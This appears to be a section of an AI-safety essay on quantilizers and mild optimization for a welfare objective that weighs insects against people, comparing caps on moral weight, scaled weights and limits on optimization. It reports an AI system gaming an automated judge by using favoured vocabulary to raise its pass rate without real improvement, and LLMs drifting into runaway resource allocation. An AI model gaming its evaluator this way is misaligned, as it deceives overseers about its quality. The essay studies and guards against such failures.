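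In another task, the models had to keep two quantities near fixed targets, so that too much was as bad as too little. At step 31 of one run, GPT-4o mini began a series of increases by adding 15 units to a quantity already far above its target. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above the target. A later post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta), makes a more qualified claim about the other quantity, which is that the models neglected it only sometimes.

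These failures differ from the winner's curse, since the models got lower rewards than a balanced strategy would have earned. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions. Both models are well behind current ones. With ten runs per task and no published failure rates, the results do not give an estimate of how often these failures happen.

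They do raise a problem for designers who use a language model as the base distribution. A model might almost never propose an extreme allocation when asked once, yet drift into one in the course of a hundred decisions. An estimate of ε from single prompts would miss this drift, so the quantilizer's cap would be based on a figure that was much too low. Designers should therefore estimate ε from runs as long as those they expect in use.

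### Signs that selection is too strong

The clearest sign that a system is exploiting its evaluator's errors is a rising score with no improvement in an independent measure of quality. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one test of its explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the automated judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Designers can check for this by having a second evaluator rescore the selected plans at several values of q or n. If the gap between the two scores widens as selection gets stronger, the system is probably exploiting errors in the first evaluator. The second evaluator must not share those errors, and it stops being useful if designers keep using its scores to tune the system.

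A sudden jump in the score can be a warning even without a second evaluator. In the worked allocation, each tenfold cut in q should raise the average score by about 0.2. If the base distribution contains a drastic plan with a probability of 0.001, the first cut raises the average by 0.28, the second by 0.97 and the third by 7.6. People should examine the plans responsible for such a jump before the system carries any of them out. The jump does not prove that anything is wrong, since a rare plan could be very good.

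Distance from the base distribution is less informative. Wahi gives an example with two sets of policies, one with a maximum KL divergence of 0.28 and the other with a maximum of 0.013. The second set has larger scoring errors because it moves towards the output that the proxy overrates. A system can therefore stay close to human behaviour by this measure and still favour outputs that the proxy overrates.

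For an impartial welfare objective, designers can independently measure human welfare but not insect welfare. The warning sign would be people faring worse than the system predicted for the plans it chose, by a margin that grows as q falls. A fall in human welfare alone is not a sign of error, because the system gives resources away on purpose. In the worked allocation, at q = 0.01, it should leave people with 94.5 percent of the resources on average.

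## Limiting optimization compared with capping moral weight

A quantilizer keeps the welfare total as its objective but limits how hard the system pursues it. Designers can instead change how the total is calculated, so that even a maximizer would not give insects everything. In the budget model, they can cap what insects add to the total or lower the weight of each insect.

### A cap on what insects contribute

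Suppose insects can add at most C to the total, however many there are. Total welfare is then

(1 − x) + min(10x, C).

Until insects reach the cap, each percentage point of the budget moved to them adds 0.09 to the total. After that, each point subtracts 0.01, because people still lose and the insects' gains no longer count. A maximizer therefore picks x = C/10. If C = 1, which lets insects count for as much as an all-human world, they get a tenth of the resources.

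That allocation is moderate, but it lies exactly where the cap begins to bind, so whoever chooses C has more or less chosen the allocation. If a unit of resources yields k times as much welfare for insects as for people, and k is greater than both 1 and C, the maximizer gives insects a share C/k of the resources. Oddly, this means that insects receive less the better they are at turning resources into welfare.

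| Insects' yield k | Insects' share without a cap | Insects' share with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 (yayflies) | 100% | 0.01% |

People do worst when insects are only slightly the better investment, and the jump between k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 is almost as large as without a cap. A smaller C removes most of that jump. When C is below 1, the insects' share can never exceed C, so C = 0.1 guarantees people at least 90 percent of the resources at any yield. But with C = 0.1, insects would get only 1 percent at k = 10.

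Uncertainty about the yield raises the share spent on insects. If k is equally likely to be 5 or 10 and C is 1, the best x is 0.2, because the system spends enough for insects to reach the cap even if k is 5. But a cap that applies to every possible outcome handles long shots well. A plan with a one in a thousand chance of creating astronomical insect bliss can add at most C/1,000 to expected welfare, while a quantilizer without a cap might rank that plan first.

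Designers also have to decide which animals share a cap. If the cap covers only insects, and mites yield 5 units of welfare per unit of resources, a maximizer with C = 1 gives insects 10 percent, mites 90 percent and people nothing. Giving each group its own cap does not protect people if there are many groups, since ten groups, each with a yield of 10 and a cap of 1, would use up the whole budget. A single cap for all small animals does protect people, but the maximizer then spends the entire allowance on the most efficient kind.

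Wild insects are a further problem for caps. If their lives are good and each has a weight of one millionth, the insects now alive contribute 1,250 times as much as humanity. A cap of 1 is therefore reached before the system acts, and the system could let 99.9 percent of the world's insects die without lowering its score. If their lives are bad, designers need a matching floor on how much insects can subtract. With a floor of −1, ending 99.9 percent of insect suffering would not raise the score.

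### Do small harms add up without limit?

Some moral philosophers would defend a limit of this kind on principle. Knutsson (2015), in *The Moral Importance of Invertebrates Such as Insects*, notes that several ethicists who think numbers matter still hold that no quantity of minor harms can be as bad as one sufficiently severe harm. If everyone on Earth stubbed a toe, that would not seem like a disaster. If insects can suffer only minor harms, their suffering may not add up to a catastrophe either.

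Knutsson gives two replies. One is that enough minor harms can outweigh a severe one, as the philosopher Alastair Norcross has argued. The other is that insects may be capable of great suffering. If pain evolved to make animals avoid injury, very faint pain might not be enough, which is some reason to expect insects' pain to be strong. Knutsson does not treat this argument as decisive, and concludes that the large number of small animals may or may not matter much.

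Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, tests the principle behind such limits by imagining beings with far greater capacities than ours. Suppose we could either give one of them a benefit a million times larger than the largest possible human benefit, or give a billion people that largest human benefit. Helping the people would do a thousand times as much good. But a rule that comparatively tiny benefits can never outweigh a large one would favour the single being, which seems clearly wrong. One could reply that human benefits pass some absolute threshold and insect benefits do not. Lohmar finds this "suspiciously convenient", since the more capable beings would presumably put the threshold above anything a human can enjoy.

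A cap is less severe than the rule Lohmar rejects, because insects' interests count until they reach the cap. Beyond that point, one human headache outweighs any further benefit to insects. In an adapted version of Lohmar's case, if the more capable beings ran the AI and capped humanity's contribution at half of one of their own benefits, the billion people would lose to the single being.

Lohmar tentatively suggests a different filter, on which a benefit can compete with a much larger one only if it is big enough either in absolute terms or relative to what the recipient's life can contain. No number of toothaches or headaches could then outweigh human lives, but enough insect lives could. Applied to an AI, this filter would stop a policy that makes every insect's life a tenth of a percent better from outweighing the welfare of every living person, because each insect's benefit is tiny by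 both measures. It would not stop numerical swamping in general, since the AI could still save or create enormous numbers of insect lives.

### Weights that follow resource needs

Designers could instead try to choose weights that give a maximizer no reason to prefer one species over another. One writer proposed the thought experiment in which an AI replaces people with ants, then looked for such weights, starting with the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. A human has around 10¹⁴ and an ant around 10⁸. If moral weight is proportional to the logarithm of that number, a human counts for 14 and an ant for 8, so the ants still outweigh humanity by more than a million to one.

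Any rule has the same problem unless it makes weight proportional to resource needs, because some body size will offer the most weight per unit of resources. In the budget model, proportional scaling gives an insect a weight of 10⁻⁷, so k equals 1 and every division of the budget scores the same.

This removes the reason to choose an extreme but gives no reason to choose anything else. The system might give insects half the resources or all of them, and something other than the welfare total has to decide. Overestimating an insect's resource needs by just 1 percent is also enough to give insects everything. Getting the weights right would mean assigning values to energy, space, each chemical element and much else for tens of millions of species, and revising those values whenever scarcities change.

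The proposal therefore adds a second adjustment, in which each individual's weight falls as its species becomes more numerous. As an illustration, let weight be proportional to P⁻ᵃ, where P is the population and a is between 0 and 1. Let m be the factor by which the designers have overestimated insects' resource needs, and suppose that humans and insects would divide the budget equally if m were 1. A maximizer then chooses the x for which

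x/(1 − x) = m^(1/a).

With a = 0.1, a 1 percent error raises the insects' share from 50 to 52.5 percent, and a 10 percent error raises it to 72 percent. With a = 0.5, the same errors raise it to only 50.5 and 55 percent. Small errors no longer determine the whole allocation. However, the even split came from treating all insects as one group. If ten million species each had the same curve, humans would receive one ten-millionth of the resources. To avoid that, designers would have to set the constants for each species according to the population they wanted it to have.

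The author concedes that the scheme is a fudge factor, chosen for the results it gives. The closest thing to a moral justification would be to give every species equal weight and divide that weight among its members. But then a hundred people would count for as much as ten billion, and the AI would have a reason to shrink every population so that the survivors could live better. Scaling by resource needs also has little to do with what animals feel. A mouse eats several times as much as a lizard of the same size, so its pain would count for several times as much even if both animals felt the same pain.

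The scheme would also be expensive for people. If a rich future society spent a million dollars a year on each human, it would spend about ten cents on each ant. For 20 quadrillion ants, that comes to 2 quadrillion dollars a year, compared with 8 quadrillion for humans. The author ends by giving up on an impartial welfare objective altogether, recommending that animals have moral weight only to the extent that people care about them, at least until technology makes something better practical.

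### Whether a moderate weight is arbitrary

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue And What To Do About It*, asks readers to imagine that the world is full of tiny inhabited worlds that we constantly destroy, as in the children's book *Horton Hears a Who!* Someone who sees insects this way could object to capping or tuning their moral weight. They could argue that there are so many insects that their welfare matters either more than everything else or hardly at all, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if each insect mattered just enough to make the total moderately important.

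For insects to have between a tenth and ten times humanity's total moral weight, each must count for between 8 × 10⁻¹¹ and 8 × 10⁻⁹ of a human. If someone's uncertainty about the weight were spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude that included this range, the chance of landing in it would be one in five. Someone could therefore honestly reach a moderate answer. For example, if they put the chance of insect sentience at one in 100,000 and the strength of an insect's feelings at one ten-thousandth of ours, each insect would have a weight of 10⁻⁹, and insects would matter 1.25 times as much as humans in total.

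The objection is to setting moral weights by working backwards from a desired conclusion. If biologists discovered that there were a hundred times as many insects as they had thought, a designer who wanted to keep the same moderate conclusion would have to cut each insect's weight by a factor of a hundred, even though the discovery would not be evidence about what an insect feels. A cap has this fault built in, because the value of helping one insect falls to zero once enough others are doing well, even if they live on another continent.

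Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a related complaint about three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. They think all three books start from principles that invite a drastic loss of priority for humans but settle for modest conclusions, which might be "unwarranted timidity". A moral weight chosen to give a modest result could be criticized in the same way.

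#### The reply from moral uncertainty

A defender of moderation can reply that the weight itself need not be moderate. Someone might give 25 percent credence to strict utilitarianism, under which insects are hugely important, and 25 percent to an ethics of character, under which they are a minor concern. The rest might go to views that mostly put humans first or barely address insects. If about 30 percent of this person's credence supports making insects a priority, it seems reasonable to treat them as moderately important.

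The usual answer is that uncertainty does not produce moderation if one takes expected values. If there is a 50 percent chance that all insects together matter 10,000 times as much as all humans together, and a 50 percent chance that insects don't matter at all, then insects matter 5,000 times as much in expectation.

That answer depends on a common unit. If the second possibility is that insects matter one ten-thousandth as much as humans, the result flips with the choice of unit. In units of human importance, insects matter about 5,000 times as much in expectation, but in units of insect importance, humans matter about 5,000 times as much. Fixing the unit is reasonable when the uncertainty is about facts, for example if we know how strong human pain is and want to know how an insect's pain compares. It is harder to justify when the uncertainty is between moral theories that have no common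 scale of importance.

For that kind of doubt, some philosophers favour a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. In the simplest version, each delegation controls a matching share of the budget, so if insects' delegation has 30 percent of the seats, x = 0.3 whether k is 10 or 10,000. The allocation is moderate without anyone having to tune a weight. The credences could be wrong, and people will disagree about whose to use, but they are at least judgments about the theories rather than numbers chosen to produce a particular result.

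### Is q any less arbitrary?

A designer who wants insects to get 5.5 percent of the budget can set C = 0.55 and maximize, or use human planners as the base distribution and set q = 0.01. Either number is arbitrary if the designer chose it by working backwards from 5.5 percent.

The cap C is a judgment about how much insects can matter, and no experiment could show that it should be 0.55. Designers can base q on evidence about the system, such as the chance of a drastic plan or, as *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes, a bound on the objective's error. If the objective turns out to be more accurate than they thought, they have a reason to lower q but not to change C.

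A quantilizer still depends on moral judgments, such as the decision to start from human planners' views about animals. Schwitzgebel offers some support for that decision in a comment on the critical review, saying there is a case for a principled conservatism in the tradition of Edmund Burke and for a cautious rule against spoiling things that are already good. A quantilizer based on human plans could be one way to follow such a rule, but people would have to accept the rule as a moral principle.

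Justifying quantilization by the risk of error also leaves people unprotected when that risk is small. MIRI motivated quantilizers with goals that leave out something the operators care about, such as an AI told to make money on the stock market that does not care whether it causes a crash. If the welfare total leaves nothing out and the forecasts are good, this reason for a large q disappears. The designers should then let q approach zero, and people lose nearly everything. A cap would still protect people in that case, because it limits insects' total importance even when every estimate is right.

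### The ranking is still swamped

Quantilizing limits how far the system moves from ordinary human plans, but insect welfare can still determine which of those plans rank highest. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when maximizing a simplified measure, such as test scores in place of education, is harmful. Total welfare can similarly leave out something important. Once insect welfare dominates the total, ranking plans by total welfare is practically the same as ranking them by insect welfare, and human welfare barely affects the result.

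A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose human plans differ in their effects on people and on insects, that both effects are normally distributed, and that the correlation between them is −0.3, so plans that are good for insects tend to be slightly bad for people. If insects decide the ranking, the expected change in human welfare, in standard deviations from the average plan, is

−0.3 × φ(z)/q,

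where z is the point that a fraction q of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there.

| q | Insects' expected gain | People's expected change, correlation −0.3 | People's expected change, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.95 | −1.48 | 0 |

At q = 0.01, people would be worse off than under the average human plan about 80 percent of the time. How much worse off depends on how widely human plans vary in their effect on human welfare. Even at q = 10⁻⁶, the average loss is only about 1.5 percent if one standard deviation is 1 percent of human welfare, but it rises to about 30 percent if one standard deviation is 20 percent.

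Heavier tails would make the losses larger. In the worked allocation, everything insects gain comes from people, so the correlation is −1. A normal distribution would then predict a loss of 1.75 standard deviations at q = 0.1 and 4.95 at q = 10⁻⁶. With the Beta(1, 99) distribution, the losses are 2.3 and 13 standard deviations.

When the system's objective has zero correlation with human welfare, people fare no better or worse on average than if the system picked plans at random. They miss out on the improvement of 1.75 standard deviations that a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked plans by human welfare would have achieved.

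Changing the weight can reverse these results in a way that changing q cannot. Let s be the spread of plans' effects on insects, after weighting, divided by the spread of their effects on people. The correlation between human welfare and the total is then

(1 − 0.3s) / √(1 + s² − 0.6s).

| Spread of insect effects relative to human effects, s | People's expected change at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.04 |
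| 3.3 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.36 |
| 1,250 | −0.53 |

When the two spreads are equal, people and insects both gain 1.04 standard deviations. Moving from s = 1,250 to s = 1 therefore lowers the result for insects by about 0.7 standard deviations and raises it for people by about 1.6. When insect welfare determines the ranking, raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 only reduces people's loss from 0.80 to 0.53 standard deviations, and no value of q turns the loss into a gain.

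### How the remedies respond when conditions change

In the table, the cap covers all small animals together, the scaled weights are the simple proportional kind, and the base distribution stays fixed unless stated otherwise.

| What changes | Cap C with a maximizer | Weights scaled to resource needs, with a maximizer | Quantilizer without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' weight for insects is ten times too high | Insects get a tenth of the share they should, if the cap binds either way | No effect, since the weight does not depend on what insects feel; an error in resource needs brings back the extreme | No effect unless the error changes the ranking |
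| There are more insects than expected | The cap fills sooner, and further insects count for nothing | The best division of a new budget is unchanged, but effects on existing insects count for more | Effects on wild insects, if counted, dominate the ranking even more |
| A more efficient kind of being appears | It takes the whole allowance and needs fewer resources, so people keep more | It gets everything until designers recalculate its weight | Plans that use it become at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution |
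| The AI becomes more capable | It reaches the cap more exactly, and finds beings that the cap's wording does not cover | It finds whichever species has the most mistaken weight | It ranks plans more accurately, but the 1/q limit stays the same |

Quantilizing adds little to scaled weights. When the weights are exactly right, all plans tie, and a quantilizer that breaks ties in proportion to base probability copies the planners. Even a 1 percent error in the weights restores the full ranking. At q = 0.1, however, the quantilizer would then give insects 3.3 percent, while a maximizer would give them everything.

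A cap and a quantilizer complement each other better. In the worked allocation, one human plan in a thousand gives insects everything. With C = 1, that plan scores only 1, the same as giving insects nothing, so it drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The cap lowers a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of choosing that plan from one in ten to zero, and the insects' average share from 15 to 5.5 percent. As q shrinks further, their share approaches 10 percent, the optimum under the cap, instead of 100.

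The quantilizer in turn limits the damage from a badly designed cap. If insects yield only 1.01 times as much as people, a maximizer with C = 1 gives them 99 percent of the resources, while a 0.1-quantilizer with the same cap gives them 3.3 percent on average. If the cap's wording leaves out mites, a plan to give everything to mites may rank first, but the quantilizer chooses it at most 1/q times as often as the planners would.

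Combining the cap with quantilization also helps when plans' effects on insects and people are correlated. Suppose the cap is set at the insect welfare that the average plan produces, and insects still outweigh people below it. Every plan above the cap then ties on insect welfare, so only human welfare distinguishes them. With a correlation of −0.3 and q = 0.1, adding the cap means that people gain about 1.1 standard deviations instead of losing 0.53, while insects gain about 0.65 instead of 1.75.

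To set that cap, the designers need to forecast how insects would fare under ordinary plans, but they do not need to know how much an insect's welfare is worth compared with a person's. However, if ordinary plans treat insects terribly, the cap will be low, and the system will have no reason to treat them better than the average human planner would.

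## What a mild optimizer would forgo

An impartial welfare objective can also measure the welfare lost by limiting it. In the worked allocation, copying the human planners yields a total welfare of 1.09 and maximizing yields 10, so the attainable improvement is 8.91. A quantilizer's expected welfare is 10 − 8.91 × q^(1/99), so the share of the attainable improvement that it gains is

1 − q^(1/99).

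Measured by the objective itself, a quantilizer achieves 2.3 percent of the possible gain at q = 0.1, 4.5 percent at q = 0.01 and 13 percent at q = 10⁻⁶. Even when it picks from the best millionth of human plans, it forgoes 87 percent of the possible gain.

These shares stay the same however efficient the insects are, because a higher yield raises the gain and the maximum in the same proportion. But the absolute loss grows. If one unit is the welfare of an all-human world, the quantilizer at q = 0.01 forgoes about 8.5 units when insects yield 10 times as much welfare as people, and about 9,450 units when yayflies yield 10,000 times as much.

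The figures depend heavily on how generous the planners are to insects. The worked allocation uses a distribution from the Beta(1, b) family, for which the share gained is 1 − q^(1/b). Smaller values of b describe more generous planners.

| Planners' average share for insects | Gain at q = 0.1 | Gain at q = 0.01 | Gain at q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (b = 99) | 2.3% | 4.5% | 13% |
| 10% (b = 9) | 23% | 40% | 78% |
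| 50% (b = 1) | 90% | 99% | 99.9999% |

A 0.1-quantilizer gains more than a 10⁻⁶-quantilizer if the first is based on planners who would give insects a tenth of the budget and the second on planners who would give them a hundredth. Persuading planners to give insects more might therefore do more for insects than lowering q.

### How the spread of outcomes changes the price

The budget model has a fixed maximum, but the values of real plans may be distributed differently. If they follow a normal distribution, the top fraction q of plans averages φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the cutoff for that fraction. At q = 0.01, this is 2.7 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 20 percent of the mean, the top 1 percent of plans are on average only about 1.5 times as good as the average plan.

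A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. The probability that a plan's value exceeds v is (m/v)^α, where m is the lowest possible value and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The plans above any cutoff follow a Pareto distribution with the same α, so their average is a fixed multiple of the cutoff. The cutoff for the top fraction q is m × q^(−1/α), and the top fraction therefore averages

q^(−1/α) × the overall mean,

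provided that α is greater than 1. With α = 1.5 and q = 0.01, this is about 22 times the mean.

Heavy tails thus make mild optimization look very productive, but they also make it forgo far more, because the very best plans are even better than the ones it picks. Suppose an unrestricted system could search hard enough to pick from the top trillionth of plans. The next table shows how much of that system's improvement over the average plan a quantilizer would achieve. It includes the exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than the normal distribution's and lighter than the Pareto's.

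| Distribution of plans' values | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24% | 37% | 69% |
| Exponential | 8% | 17% | 50% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.000004% | 0.00002% | 0.01% |

If plans vary in value the way people vary in height, a limit of q = 0.01 keeps over a third of the value the harder search would find, but it keeps almost none if plans vary the way people do in wealth.

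### The same limit on disasters and reforms

The cap that makes disasters rare also limits reforms, as the example of closing factory farms showed. If human planners would choose a reform with probability p, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most p/q, however much good it would do. At q = 0.1, a reform that only one planner in a million would choose has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being selected.

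MIRI acknowledged this when it introduced quantilizers, noting that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI. One of its examples is a system that has to cure cancer. If the base distribution assigns very low probability to cutting cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease, the quantilizer is unlikely to do so. But the same mechanism makes it unlikely to use an excellent treatment that every oncologist would find bizarre.

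Lowering q does not improve the mixture of reforms and disasters. Suppose the highest-ranked plans include a reform worth G with base probability p and a disaster costing H with base probability ε, and other plans make no difference. As long as q is at least p + ε, the expected effect is

(pG − εH)/q.

If the planners choose the reform and the disaster with probability 0.001 each, and the reform adds 1 unit while the disaster removes 5, copying the planners loses 0.004 units on average and a 0.1-quantilizer loses 0.04. If the reform adds 5 and the disaster removes 1, these losses become gains of the same size. Designers can make the average result positive by improving the objective or vetting the base distribution, but changing q only changes its size.

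At q = 0.1, a quantilizer is certain to choose a top-ranked reform once a tenth of planners would choose it. It can therefore act on a minority's moral view long before the majority accepts it, if designers keep the base distribution up to date, but it cannot act on a view that nobody holds yet.

Arbital describes a version of quantilizing that works with outcomes instead of plans and compares them with what would happen if the system did nothing. This can be thought of as maximizing against an adversary who can add any amount of hidden harm to some outcomes, as long as the average harm from doing nothing stays within a limit. The adversary can add the most harm to outcomes that are unlikely if the system does nothing. For instance, if the limit is 0.004 units, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance of happening when the system does nothing could hide a harm of 4,000 units.

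A world without people and a world without factory farms may both be improbable enough that a quantilizer would steer away from them. According to Arbital, if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer would apparently aim to fall short of them.

### The case that the loss is vast

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying its use of resources in space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Every century of delay therefore forfeits the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, or 10²⁹ per second. Even if only biological humans count, at 10¹⁰ per star, the loss is over ten trillion potential lives per second.

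The argument also works with a non-utilitarian account of welfare, such as one on which a good life also needs friendship, achievement or beauty, provided that a person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy or because it comes later. Bostrom adds that only some significant part of the good needs to add up in this way.

Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing risk matters more than settling the stars quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A temporary limit on optimization is a form of delay. If value would accrue evenly over a billion years, a century in which the system achieved nothing would lose one ten-millionth of the total, so reducing the risk by more than one in ten million would justify the limit.

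A permanent limit is different because the welfare lost to it never stops growing. By Bostrom's reasoning, designers should worry much less about the value of q this century than about whether anyone will be able to change it later.

In "No Easy Eutopia", a 2025 essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with peace, restored nature and minimal animal suffering. They ask what fraction of the best feasible future's value it would achieve, on a scale where human extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

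On views that value resources linearly, the fraction is tiny. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The resources also have to go to the right things, even if a civilization uses every galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, like the Pareto distribution above, so the best use of matter produces far more value than almost any other.

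There is some evidence for a fat tail in human experience. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Uncertainty also supports a fat tail, since someone who gives even modest credence to a fat-tailed distribution should end up with one after averaging over the possibilities.

The essay also models the value of the future as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one bad factor can ruin the whole. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A quantilizer could do quite well here. If the base distribution covered all these futures, a quantilizer sampling from the top 1 percent would average 0.36, compared with about 0.48 for a future at the 99.9th percentile.

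A quantilizer would do much worse if planners almost never got one of the factors right. Suppose the treatment of animals is one factor, and only one plan in a thousand raises it from 0.05 to 1. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most 10 percent of the time. The rest of the time, its success on the other four factors is multiplied by 0.05.

Forethought's essay gives historical reasons to take this possibility seriously. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other severe wrongs, often without recognizing them as wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think animal farming today may cause enough suffering to cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They conclude that a society would probably have to optimize deliberately for a near-best future to reach one, and a quantilizer limits that kind of optimization.

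They count one future as worth half as much as another if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the other and extinction. In the worked allocation, a 0.01-quantilizer produces 1.495 units out of a possible 10. Under the objective, a maximizer is therefore better than this quantilizer even if it has an 84 percent chance of leaving a world with no welfare, as long as it otherwise achieves the full 10.

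But if only a narrow range of futures is near the best, maximizing an objective with a small mistake in it will probably miss that range. The essay's example is a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without autonomy or growth. If only conscious experience matters, this may be close to the best possible future, and a rich human civilization would be a huge waste of resources. If knowledge, friendship and achievement also matter, a future of happiness machines would lose almost all the possible value. A fat tail therefore increases the loss from maximizing the wrong objective as well as the loss from limiting optimization.

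### The case that the loss is small

A mild optimizer forgoes less when returns diminish. If total welfare is √(1 − x) + 10√x instead of 1 + 9x, a 0.01-quantilizer gains about 17 percent of the attainable improvement instead of 4.5 percent. If the value of insect welfare has a ceiling, the quantilizer can forgo almost nothing. For example, if each additional 2 percent of the budget closes 63 percent of the remaining gap to the ceiling, copying the planners achieves a third of the ceiling on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer achieves 93 percent while leaving people with 94.5 percent of the resources.

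MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that ceilings of this kind solve the problem for most moral views. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity's contribution is so small that value rises almost linearly with it. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, one has to decide how to combine good and bad. Applying a separate ceiling to each makes even small amounts of suffering decisive. In their example, a civilization spread over 10²² stars falls short of a mostly good future if the resources of a single star go to bad ends.

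Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling is more forgiving. But it has the odd result that, when good and bad nearly balance across millions of galaxies, one more happy solar system can turn a worthless future into an excellent one. The order matters a great deal for an impartial welfare objective. A quantilizer that brings the value of happy insects close to its ceiling but leaves factory farms open does well if the bad is subtracted first, but may do badly if the ceiling is applied first.

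A stronger reason to think the loss is small is that maximizing may not achieve the gains a mild optimizer would supposedly forgo. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses an agent that maximizes a proxy for what people want. Unless designers use an astronomical number of bits to specify the proxy, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe, and it would do better to follow an uninformed policy that maintains today's level of performance. An agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities, however, can improve on that level. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law".

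If this result applies to welfare, a comparison with the maximizer's score of 10 overstates the welfare lost by limiting optimization, since no real maximizer would deliver a world that good. The relevant comparison is with human planners. A 0.01-quantilizer scores 0.405 above their 1.09, a 37 percent improvement before subtracting any hidden harm. But the paper proves only that, for any number of bits, some proxy exists with which a constrained agent does better than today, and designers would still have to find that proxy.

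They would also have to stop at the right point. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance when further optimization will become harmful, so developers should stop early to leave a safety margin. In the earlier best-of-n illustration, where true welfare peaked at 61 draws, stopping early at 10 loses 0.08 units relative to the peak, while continuing to 1,000 loses 0.72.

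#### Uncertainty about how much is at stake

Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling needs a way to compare the two possibilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much depends on the method, using an example that resembles the choice between a quantilizer and a maximizer.

| Outcome | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
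| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

They divide their credence equally among three moral views. On the first, value has no ceiling and the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001. On the other two, the value of good outcomes has a ceiling and this utopia is worth 0.8. On one of these two, the worst future is also 10,000 times as bad as the best is good.

If all three views assign the same value to the difference between extinction and the best future, the safety-focused option scores about 0.5 and the upside-focused option about −330. This gap comes almost entirely from the view that treats dystopia as 10,000 times as bad. Without that view, the upside-focused option scores higher, 0.60 to 0.41.

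Other ways of putting the views on a common scale give different results. When MacAskill and Moorhouse make the typical spread of outcomes equally important on every view, the safety-focused option is only slightly ahead. When they compare the views in pairs, looking for outcomes that both seem to value equally, the upside-focused option is far ahead. They think the more plausible methods give views that put no ceiling on value more influence over choices between good futures. Moral uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the value that mild optimization forgoes, though it can still justify a limit if extremely bad outcomes are possible.

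Describing a future's value as a fraction of the best feasible future's can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best may sound barren or neutral when it is not. Most people would consider today's world wonderful if all its harm and pain were removed, yet that world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

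### Whether doing less than the best can be right

Moral philosophers also disagree about whether it is acceptable to stop short of the maximum. In *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), Michael Slote defended the view that an act can be right if its consequences are good enough, even when a better act is available. In one of his examples, a hotel manager finding free accommodation for a stranded family picks the first suitable cabin on the list without checking whether there is a better one, and it seems harsh to call this wrong.

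Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) objects that the view permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose total welfare will reach 10 if nobody interferes, and 5.5 is good enough. Someone who deliberately brings it down to 5.5 has still produced a good enough outcome, so the view permits the sabotage. For the same reason, it would permit a hotel manager to lock the family out of a better cabin they have already found.

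In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell tries to avoid this by limiting how much willpower morality demands, instead of how good the results must be. On this view, people must still do as much good as they can with the effort they actually make, so sabotage is wrong if it takes at least as much effort as leaving things alone. Critics reply that the revised view can still permit terrible acts, including murder.

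Bradley's objection applies directly to an AI that accepts any plan above a welfare threshold. A quantilizer mostly avoids it because it ranks sabotage below leaving things alone. If at least a tenth of human planners would leave things alone, and no other plan is better than that, a 0.1-quantilizer never chooses sabotage. A quantilizer is closer to Chappell's agent because it maximizes expected utility without making any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is among human planners. But it may still pass over a plan that it ranks higher and that is no harder to carry out. A person who did this when choosing which victims to rescue would need a good excuse.

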